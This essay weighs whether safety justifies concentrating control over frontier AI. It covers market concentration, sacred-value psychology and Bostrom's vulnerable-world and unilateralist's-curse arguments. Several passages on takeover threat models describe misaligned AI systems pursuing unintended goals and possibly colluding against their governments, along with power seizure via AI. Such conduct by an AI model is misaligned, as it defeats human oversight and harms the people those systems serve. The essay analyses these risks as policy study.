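# Can safety justify concentrating control over frontier AI?

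## What concentrated control over frontier AI means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and several of the people who run those companies say that humans could lose control of the systems. Governments and citizens therefore have to decide whether to let fewer people control the most capable systems in return for a lower chance of catastrophe. Some opponents doubt that this would reduce the risk, or fear the few who would be left in charge more than they fear the technology. Others treat liberty and self-government as sacred values that a community does not trade at all, so for them the size of the risk does not settle the matter.

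*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by the academic computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez, describes a debate between two camps. One camp holds that bad actors could use frontier models to disrupt society, so access needs tight regulation and the ability to build such models should not spread. The other sees the safety argument, sincere or not, as a way to restrict competition and concentrate power in the laboratories, and considers that concentration the greatest danger. Asawa and Gonzalez find both worries legitimate and the choice between them a false one. Whether it is false depends a good deal on what "control" means, and people in this debate use the word in several ways.

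### Four powers

One form of control over frontier AI is the power to build a system, which takes chips, data, money and people who know how to train it. Another is the power to hold its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and change it, without asking the developer. Using a system is a much weaker power, because whoever runs the service can filter the answers, keep a record or close the user's account. The fourth is the power to set the rules for who may build, hold or use a system, and on what terms.

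Control over a frontier AI model includes building it, holding it, using it and making the rules for it, and any one of these can be concentrated without the others. For example, a model might be able to design both new medicines and new poisons. If one company trains it and then publishes the weights, only the building is concentrated, since thousands of people then hold the model, use it and make their own rules for it. If fifty universities train it together, keep the only copy in one guarded data centre, and let any chemist in the world send it questions under rules that an assembly of countries votes on, only the holding is concentrated. If each university trains and keeps its own copy, and the assembly lets only two vaccine institutes use them, only the use is concentrated. If hundreds of firms build, hold and sell such models to anyone who pays, but a single official decides what any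 of them may release, only the rule-making is concentrated.

A remedy aimed at one kind of power over frontier AI can leave the others unchanged. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) defines governing as setting rules for how people should use systems and resources, and he says that governing something does not mean controlling it absolutely. A regulator can have great power over frontier AI without holding a model. Holding a model's weights is a different kind of power, because the holder can remove the model's safeguards, often, as Ball notes, with very little computing power. Open weights, meaning weights that the developer publishes, therefore raise harder questions than subscriptions do, since a company can close an account but cannot recall files that strangers have copied.

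Control over frontier AI is concentrated when few parties decide who may build, hold or use it, and on what terms. A holder is a person, company or state that can run a frontier system without anyone else's permission. A model could therefore have hundreds of millions of users but only one holder.

### Three dangers

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or permanent tyranny. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a stricter threshold. They distinguish human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which no recovery is possible, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any real influence over its long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, though people might still live comfortably. They argue that each step from a first failure to one of these outcomes must be justified separately,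 and that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction. A restriction that looks proportionate against extinction may look excessive against a bad but recoverable disaster.

Two of the three routes to catastrophe in this debate are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The system may work exactly as its developers intended. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, traces these dangers to different causes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they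 will hold it back, or can be made to, when something looks wrong.

The remaining danger is that those who control frontier AI use it to seize power. A ruler or a company with a large enough lead in AI might no longer need the soldiers, officials and supporters whose refusal to cooperate has stopped such attempts in the past.

Most people in the debate expect misuse to grow with the number of holders, since each new holder might do harm or let someone steal the AI. They usually expect the same of loss of control, because having more developers makes it more likely that one is careless, and closer rivals have less time for caution. The risk that a holder seizes power grows instead with each holder's power relative to everyone else. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference. Cutting the number of holders ought to reduce misuse and loss of control, but it may raise the risk of a takeover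 by making the remaining holders stronger compared with the rest of the world.

This sorting is rough, and loss of control fits it least well. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) imagines a world in which every army depends on AI to protect it from every other army's AI. Developers would probably have trained these systems in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their operators never intended, they might cooperate against both governments, and having several holders would offer no protection. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a drawback of having too few systems, which is that essential institutions relying on the same models can fail at the same time.

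The risk of a seizure of power also depends on who the holders are and what restrains them, as well as how many there are. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The number should not carry much weight because it rests largely on the author's gut feeling, but the breakdown is more useful. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while the routes through the leader of an AI company come to about 8%, mainly because a company would first have to get past its own government. On this view, moving control from companies to a state could increase the danger even if the number of holders stayed the same.

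### How concentrated control is now

Only a handful of firms in each of two countries, the United States and China, are at or near the frontier of AI. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another in capability. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimated in November that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the American lead is about six and a half months. Amodei has a stake in the race and Heffernan's figure is second-hand, but their estimates of the American lead are similar.

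The high cost of developing frontier AI limits how many companies can do it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated, and one American designer, Nvidia, dominates it. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) relays estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, that by the middle of 2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date. They also supplied about 73% of the chips' calculated capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, though in a test on one large model a leading Blackwell system delivered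 roughly half of what the calculation predicted. The supply is also concentrated geographically, since firms in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

Most of the chips then go to the United States. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that draws on the same research organisation, reports that the country received about 72% of the AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but under 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* puts the two countries' combined share of the world's computing power at 90%, compared with a little over 80% in the newsletter's figures. On either count, all other countries together have a fifth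 or less.

The power to build frontier AI is somewhat less concentrated than the American lead in chips suggests. Heffernan reports the Institute for Progress's reasoning that an American advantage of about sixteen to one in the computing power used for training would by itself imply a lead of about thirteen months. Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

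Controlling a model is different from owning the machines that run it. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google alone owns about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and get almost all of it from cloud providers, which in Anthropic's case are mainly Google and Amazon. This somewhat complicates the definition of a holder. Anthropic has the weights of its models and can decide what to do with them, but to run them at scale it needs machines that belong to other companies, one of which is a direct competitor.

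Epoch AI estimated, however, that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. The rest was used for other work, but in principle a newcomer with enough money could rent some of it.

Use is the most widely spread of the four powers, with AI users in nearly 150 countries, according to GZERO Media. But use of the most capable models has begun to narrow. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites Axios reporting, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models at the leading laboratories are far more capable than anything the public can use. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. If these accounts are right, a few thousand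 laboratory employees may now be the only people who use the strongest systems.

Governments have the power to set rules for only some parts of frontier AI. Their control is strongest over hardware, where American export controls limit which chips China may buy. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models above a threshold as posing "systemic risk" and applies additional rules to them. California's SB 53 contains some of the risk assessment duties that Amodei favours. Asawa and Gonzalez record that by June 2026 the US government had also intervened directly, issuing a directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

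Beyond that, the companies have largely governed themselves. In September 2026 the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, found no new laws and no real enforcement by the end of November. Amodei's current requests to Congress are a fair guide to what American law still lacks. He asks for mandatory risk assessments and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, and government authority to block training or release. Without such laws, the laboratories decide for themselves who gets access, when, and how much outsiders may learn. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to this arrangement and points out that Amodei, who proposes the limits, runs the company that is winning the race.

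Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the structure of the AI market is still open and depends on whether the cost of entry stays high and whether models become interchangeable. If training becomes cheap and many firms catch up, the market could come to resemble the one for generic drugs. If each generation of models keeps needing more computing power, data and capital than the last, only the largest technology companies will be able to compete. A policy designed for one of these markets could do harm in the other.

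### The positions

Supporters of concentrated control would limit control over frontier AI to a state, a single project or a small trusted group. They give the most weight to misuse and loss of control over AI, and to reduce those risks they accept that whoever controls it will be powerful.

People who want control spread among many holders worry more about any powerful holder of frontier AI. They want competition and, often, open weights, so that no company or government can decide alone. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, made part of this case in his reply to Amodei. He argued that the plan dealt at length with aligning AI but not at all with aligning the officials who could switch it off.

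A third group thinks no one should control frontier AI for now, or at least no systems more advanced than today's. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Others would ban such systems only until developers could show that they were safe.

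Divided control aims to prevent any one party from controlling frontier AI, either by giving the four powers to different parties or by making several parties agree before anyone can act. Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to join. Those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Asawa and Gonzalez want publicly backed research institutions that would share knowledge of frontier systems without releasing every model.

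Few participants fit neatly into one group. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, yet he wants governments to be able to stop a particular model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praises competition as a guard against concentrated power but also proposes shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Someone has to set those limits and check that every laboratory keeps to them, so even a plan with many developers may need a strong rule-maker.

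## Sacred values: how people react to trading liberty against safety

Some opponents of concentrated control would refuse to give up liberty for safety however large the risk, and some are offended that anyone has calculated how much risk would justify it. Psychologists have studied this kind of refusal since the early 1990s, mostly by asking people about organs, votes and children rather than AI. Their results help explain why people on both sides can find their own answer obvious and the other side's shocking.

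### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. The community can be religious or secular, and the paper's examples include faith in God, racial equality and the libertarian commitment to individual autonomy.

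A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for money, as in selling a vote. A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as in paying a cleaner. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a doctor has one organ and two dying patients who need it.

Tetlock and colleagues argue that some commitments consist partly in refusing to put a price on them. A father who works out how much money he would take for his daughter has already failed her, even if he turns down every offer. They summarize this as "To compare is to destroy." They doubt that people refuse taboo trade-offs only because unlike things are hard to compare, since shoppers compare unlike things all the time without shame. If they are right, people should get angry at someone who merely considers a taboo trade-off, and angrier the longer he considers it.

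Their first experiment showed that what people consider taboo depends on their politics. They recruited 127 students from campus groups that ranged from libertarian to Marxist and asked them about 14 kinds of deal. Five were routine, such as buying food. The other nine were taboo, including buying votes, citizenship, the right to a jury trial, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo deals, though the sample included only 12 of them. They were angry instead at people who invent harms to third parties to justify restrictions.

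### The hospital experiment

The second experiment tested the prediction about time. Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In half the versions, the transplant would cost the hospital $1,000,000, which it could otherwise spend on needs such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the other half, there was only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old needed it too. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and took a long time. Then he either saved Johnny or did not.

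Each participant read one of the eight resulting stories and rated Robert's decision. The outrage score combined ratings of how bad, foolish, immoral, unfair and disgusting the decision was. Tetlock and colleagues also asked participants how willing they were to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. This question was meant to measure what they call moral cleansing, the wish to reaffirm a value after someone has threatened it.

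| Average on a scale of 1 to 7 | Johnny or the money | Johnny or another child |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage when Robert saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Outrage when he did not | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Outrage when he decided quickly | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Outrage when he decided slowly | 4.48 | 3.18 |
| Willingness to volunteer after a quick decision | 4.46 | 4.27 |
| Willingness to volunteer after a slow decision | 5.33 | 3.87 |

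People were angry when Robert chose the money over the boy, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the time he took to decide also mattered. People thought better of him for agonising over a choice between two children, but worse of him for agonising over a choice between a child and money, even if he ended up saving the child. Outrage was lowest, at 1.51, when he spent the money on Johnny at once. The average for all the cases where he spent it on Johnny was 2.45, so outrage must have been around 3.4 when he hesitated first. It was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money.

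Participants also wanted to punish Robert slightly more when money was involved (3.01 versus 2.67), and they were most willing to volunteer after reading about a slow decision between Johnny and the money. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that merely witnessing the comparison left people feeling morally soiled. They accept that the story may instead have persuaded readers that medicine needed more resources.

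All of this comes from one invented story, and its readers had nothing at stake. Robert did not have to choose between liberty and safety, so applying the results to AI goes beyond what was tested. Still, the answers about votes and jury trials suggest that many people would not put a price on some political rights.

### Deciding for oneself

People had clear opinions of Robert, but they did not have to make a choice themselves. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) gave 84 students in Zurich choices to make. In one taboo scenario, the participant ran a village that had been badly flooded and chose between better flood protection and a more attractive village square. The tragic scenarios set flood protection or workplace safety against a second moral claim, and the routine scenario was a choice between jobs. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, the taboo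 choices averaged 2.34, the routine choice 2.89 and the tragic choices 5.25. Participants also felt worst about the tragic choices, at 4.75, compared with 3.28 for the taboo choices and 2.90 for the routine choice.

It seems that a choice can be both distasteful and easy. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut. Once a person sees that only one option involves such a value, they no longer need to weigh the options against each other.

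The evidence that taboo choices are easier than ordinary ones is weaker than it looks from the averages. The taboo scenario about the village scored 1.83 for difficulty, but the one about workplace safety scored 2.85, almost the same as the job scenario. The village choice may have been easy mainly because a prettier square matters so little. However, Hanselmann and Tanner reported the same overall pattern in a second experiment with better measures. The evidence that tragic choices are difficult is much clearer, since both tragic scenarios scored about 5 or more.

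People can also change their minds about which kind of trade-off they are looking at. In a 2003 review of this research, Tetlock concluded that people who condemn a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. In Robert's story, the million dollars would have bought better equipment and attracted talented doctors, and those save lives. If the story had only added that patients would die without them, Robert would have been choosing between lives, and readers might have respected him for taking his time, even though Johnny's operation would have cost the same.

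### Altman's statements

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spoke about trading liberty for safety several times in 2026. In a podcast interview in August, he worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and nobody else would have a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* adds that he criticised people so nervous about the risks that they "feel a need to protect the world". His complaint is close to that of the libertarian students, who were angered by people citing harm to justify restraint.

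He went further in October, in an interview with Politico's newsletter Decoded. NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks* reports that he thinks the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can do and for "people having the agency". He would not give that up even for a guarantee of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He said he understood why some people would want a single laboratory in San Francisco to keep the technology safe and hand out the benefits, but he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". But he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*.

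When Altman talks about scams, he weighs the harm against the good and concludes that the good is greater. He rejects both catastrophe and rule by one laboratory without any such calculation. But people who favour a single laboratory usually do so to prevent a catastrophe. If they were right that nothing else would work, Altman would have to accept either the catastrophe or rule by one laboratory.

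Altman's answer is that nobody has to choose. In a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *"Потеря контроля". Глава OpenAI признал* (2026), he describes loss of control and concentrated power as two roads to disaster, with a pragmatic course between them. ИноСМИ is state-owned and its headline is hostile, but the passage is consistent with what he said in August. The two sides disagree about whether such a course exists. It is also unclear where "bad things" end and catastrophe begins. He listed major hacks among the tolerable harms, but a hack that shut down a country's hospitals could kill a great many people. Altman is also not a neutral judge of how widely people should use AI, since OpenAI sells access to it.

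Anthropic replied that Altman had misdescribed its position. According to reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν (OpenAI) στο POLITICO*, a Greek version of Politico's report, a spokesperson said that the company's regulatory proposals concern only the most advanced models. The company also pointed to an August exchange in which Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to design rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller competitors. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to shut out small firms, but a weaker one to the worry about power, because people fear those who hold the most advanced models.

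The two companies' policies are closer than Altman's language suggests. reporter.gr reports that OpenAI has recently backed stricter state laws and a proposal in the House of Representatives to place outside safety evaluators inside the leading companies. Altman had also endorsed Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced models.

### Which value is sacred

The Daily Beast called Altman's message "chilling". Other coverage was calmer but changed what he had said by leaving out part of it. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, both summarised him as saying that AI's benefits justify accepting risk or harm. Altman had weighed both the benefits and "people having the agency" against that risk.

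How a reader judges Altman depends heavily on the missing word. If he meant that the world should accept harm to people in return for benefits, he looks like the Robert who kept the money. If he meant that it should accept harm so that people can keep governing their own lives, the choice is between two things that many people hold sacred, and a reader might disagree with him without being disgusted. Even then, the hospital experiment suggests that he would have done better to sound troubled by the decision, because Robert drew more outrage when he chose quickly between two children than when he took his time.

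A few hostile headlines do not show how the public reacted, and editors choose words like "terrifying" partly because they attract readers. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) thinks the attention to Altman is a mistake because the heads of technology companies benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their firms. The hospital experiment offers some support for her worry, since outrage there included a wish to punish Robert personally. People can despise Altman for what he said without getting closer to deciding who should control frontier AI.

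At least in these interviews, Altman's sacred value is people's right to direct their own future, while for many supporters of concentrated control it is human life. NDTV reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who believes that will take "benefits" to mean money.

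Each side can make the choice look easy by describing what the other side values as an ordinary good. Suppose a government plans to let only one laboratory run AI systems that could design new viruses. A supporter can say that the plan costs some companies a little revenue and saves millions of lives. An opponent can say that it makes everyone dependent on one company's permission in return for slightly more security. Both descriptions present the plan as a taboo trade-off, but they lead to opposite answers, and Hanselmann and Tanner's findings suggest that both speakers would feel sure of theirs. If the plan would both save millions of lives and leave citizens with no say over a technology that governs much of their lives, it is a tragic trade-off, and anyone who finds it easy has probably overlooked something.

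Whether the choice is tragic depends on facts as well as values. If other countries would build the same systems anyway, citizens might give up their say without saving any lives. If the laboratory might use its position to seize power, lives and liberty are at stake on both sides of the choice.

The AI case also differs from Robert's in that nobody knows who would die. Johnny will certainly die without a liver, whereas restricting a model might lower the chance of a disaster by an amount that experts dispute. People accept a small risk of death for convenience every time they drive, and they do not usually think of driving as a betrayal of human life. This may be why Altman can speak calmly of "some bad things happening". The comparison with driving is weaker for catastrophes, where even a small chance puts a very large number of people at risk.

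### What the public would accept

Most Americans think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, according to polls cited in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026). If so, most Americans do not share the calculation behind Altman's bargain, that the good is orders of magnitude larger than the harm.

People who are frightened of AI would not necessarily accept concentrated control. They might want the government to restrict access to the best systems, but they might just as well be frightened of whoever controls that access. Others might want nobody to build such systems at all. A general question about risks and benefits cannot distinguish between these views.

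A more useful survey would describe who would hold the systems, what everyone else would lose, and how far the risk would fall. It would also vary the description, because research on reframing implies that the wording could determine much of the answer. For example, a pollster could ask one group whether a single company should control the most capable AI if that would end online fraud, and ask another group the same question about preventing a pandemic. If people hold self-government sacred, the fraud question should make them angry and the pandemic question should make them hesitate. If the two groups react the same way, people probably see access to AI as an ordinary service, like a phone contract, and would give it up for a good enough reason.

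Even a good survey would measure only what people say. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a community may declare a value infinitely important and then act otherwise. People who tell a pollster they would never let one company control AI might quickly accept such control after a real attack.

### Whether refusing to compare is a mistake

Many economists would call it a mistake to refuse to weigh a sacred value against other things. Money, time and safety are all limited, so every decision trades some values against others, whether or not anybody admits it. If a hospital spends a million dollars on one child without asking what else the money could do, other patients may die as a result. In the same way, a country that rules out any limit on access to AI accepts whatever deaths open access causes. If it would instead do anything to avoid a catastrophe, it accepts whatever concentration of power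 that requires.

Outrage also makes it harder to find out what the downsides are. If people punish an official for thinking hard about a taboo trade-off, officials will learn to decide quickly or deliberate in private. That would be a bad way to make decisions about frontier AI, where the estimates are uncertain and outsiders need to check them.

On the other hand, refusing to weigh one value against another can protect people. Tetlock and colleagues write that rigidity can be commendable when someone is defending a value that holds a community together. A citizen who reconsiders his right to vote whenever he hears an argument against it may be persuaded to give it up, and the research on reframing suggests that even a weak argument could persuade him.

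A citizen has more reason to refuse to trade liberty for safety when the people describing the danger would gain from his consent. The public depends heavily on AI companies for information about the risks of unreleased models and has little means of checking it. If people cannot tell true alarms from false ones, they might do better to follow a fixed rule, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Some philosophers defend absolute rights on different grounds, which would hold even if citizens could not be deceived.

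Psychology cannot settle which of these views is right about AI. The experiments measure how people react when someone compares a sacred value with something else, not whether the comparison was justified or how much danger concentrating control would remove. People can also react the same way in defense of very different values. Tetlock and colleagues see moral outrage both in most students' response to the sale of adoption rights and in the death sentence that Iran's rulers passed on the novelist Salman Rushdie.

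## The argument that fewer holders means less risk

Supporters of concentrated control expect misuse and loss of control to become more likely as the number of holders of frontier AI grows. Their argument applies whoever the holders are. Researchers at Oxford developed most of it between 2013 and 2019, before today's AI systems existed.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning they did some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

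Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines a world where physics had turned out differently and anyone could build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could try to keep the method secret by closing physics departments, but some of the expelled physicists would guess the reason, and one of them would reveal it. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

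The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

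Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability, and having fewer holders would help with only some of them. It would clearly help if nuclear weapons were easy to make, because the danger then is that too many people can cause mass destruction. It would help less in his variation on the Cold War, where there are only two holders and each has a strong reason to attack because whichever struck first would survive almost unharmed. In a much worse form of global warming, billions of people each do slight damage because they have an incentive to. Bostrom also imagines a physics experiment that careful scientists judge safe but that destroys the planet, and a single responsible laboratory would have run it too.

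Frontier AI could create most of these problems. A model that designed viruses for anyone who asked would resemble nuclear weapons that were easy to make. Two governments that feared each other's AI might be tempted to strike first. And a developer could lose control of a system it had tested and believed to be safe, even if no other developer existed.

### Policing and global governance

Bostrom thinks that stopping technological progress altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He also thinks changing people's motives would do little. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from technologies like easy nuclear weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether it would take thousands of such people to cause devastation with a new weapon, or just one.

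The remaining options are much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. As an example of such policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance would also be needed, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others, and states themselves may have reasons to use a destructive technology. Bostrom thinks that with both, the world could survive most vulnerabilities and keep inventing things.

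He also suggests narrower measures. For instance, governments could restrict DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. Biologists would still get the DNA they need, but they would no longer have the machines. An AI company does something similar when it lets people query its model but keeps the weights to itself.

Someone who cares about liberty might favour concentrated control because it could require less surveillance. If a dangerous AI system exists only in five guarded data centres, the government can monitor those sites, whereas it may have to monitor everyone if anyone can run the system at home.

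Waiting for clear evidence of danger might not work. Bostrom points out that a surveillance system takes years to build, whereas a blogger could explain how to turn a new discovery into a weapon within days of its publication. The same problem arises with open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He concludes only that the possibility that it is true gives people a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He leaves open whether the drawbacks of these measures outweigh that reason, and says almost nothing about them because he considers them well known.

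The drawbacks Bostrom does mention are serious. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because an ideology or interest group that captured it might never let anyone try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for the first ruler who wanted it. Bostrom suggests designing such a system so that it needs permission from several independent parties to operate, but he does not know how well this would work. He also defines "technology" broadly enough to include ideologies and institutional designs, so a system of total surveillance could in principle be a black ball itself.

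Bostrom says little about legitimacy in this argument. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. People who object to concentrated control because it undermines self-government could accept everything he says about the urn and still reject that solution.

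### The unilateralist's curse

Easily made nuclear weapons would be dangerous mainly because a few people are malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that having many holders can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. In one of its examples, twenty countries are able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. The most optimistic country therefore decides for everyone, and it has probably made a mistake.

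In their model, several people can each take the same action, and each does so if they estimate its value to be above zero. Their estimates contain random errors, so a person may wrongly judge a harmful action to be good. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the action is one standard deviation worse than doing nothing. A single person then goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

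The same reasoning applies to a fatal act of any kind. If each holder of an AI system has probability p of committing one, each has probability 1 − p of not doing so. If the holders are independent of one another, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1%, the chance of catastrophe is about 5% for five holders and 63% for 100.

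The total also depends on p, the risk from each holder. Safeguards that cut p from 1% to 0.05% would bring the total for 100 holders down to about 5%, which is as much as excluding 95 of them would achieve. If the 1% is a yearly risk, the total for five holders will reach 63% after twenty years. Limiting the number of holders therefore delays the risk, but the delay helps only if somebody uses it to lower p.

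Mathematically, the total risk approaches certainty as the number of holders grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier working paper by Bostrom and colleagues, notes one exception. If errors have an upper limit that keeps any holder from making a large enough mistake, the risk stays at zero however many holders there are. A safeguard that no holder could remove might have this effect on AI, but open weights make such safeguards hard to build.

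### Shared mistakes

The 63% figure is based on the assumption that the holders make mistakes independently. The working paper acknowledges that real people would probably have overlapping information, but does not calculate how this would change the result. The table below shows the effect in some invented cases. In every row, a single holder has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| | 1 holder | 5 holders | 100 holders |
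|---|---|---|---|
| Holders make mistakes independently | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| Half of each holder's risk comes from a cause that all share | 1% | 3% | 40% |
| The technology is 90% likely to be harmless; if it is not, each holder has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| All holders make exactly the same mistakes | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The row about a technology that may be harmless is perhaps the closest to the debate about AI, since people disagree about whether the danger exists at all. In that case, cutting the number of holders from 100 to five would lower the risk from 10% to 4%. This is still a substantial benefit, but much smaller than the fall from 63% to 5% that the simple formula gives.

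Correlation probably matters more for loss of control than for misuse, because leading developers train their models in similar ways, while terrorists and criminals have less in common with one another. If so, the formula is more reliable for estimating the effect of more people being able to misuse a model than the effect of a sixth laboratory training one.

### When one holder can block another

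The formula also assumes that nobody can stop a holder who decides to act. If all the holders had to agree first, a fatal mistake would happen only if every one of them made it, but any one of them could also block a good idea. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic holder now decides. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

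A majority vote avoids both problems. Suppose each of five people would wrongly approve a harmful action 16% of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that the action goes ahead is 58%. If three of the five have to agree, it falls to about 3%. The vote would also wrongly reject an action as beneficial as this one is harmful only about 3% of the time. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, majority voting also does nearly as well as knowing the true value in advance.

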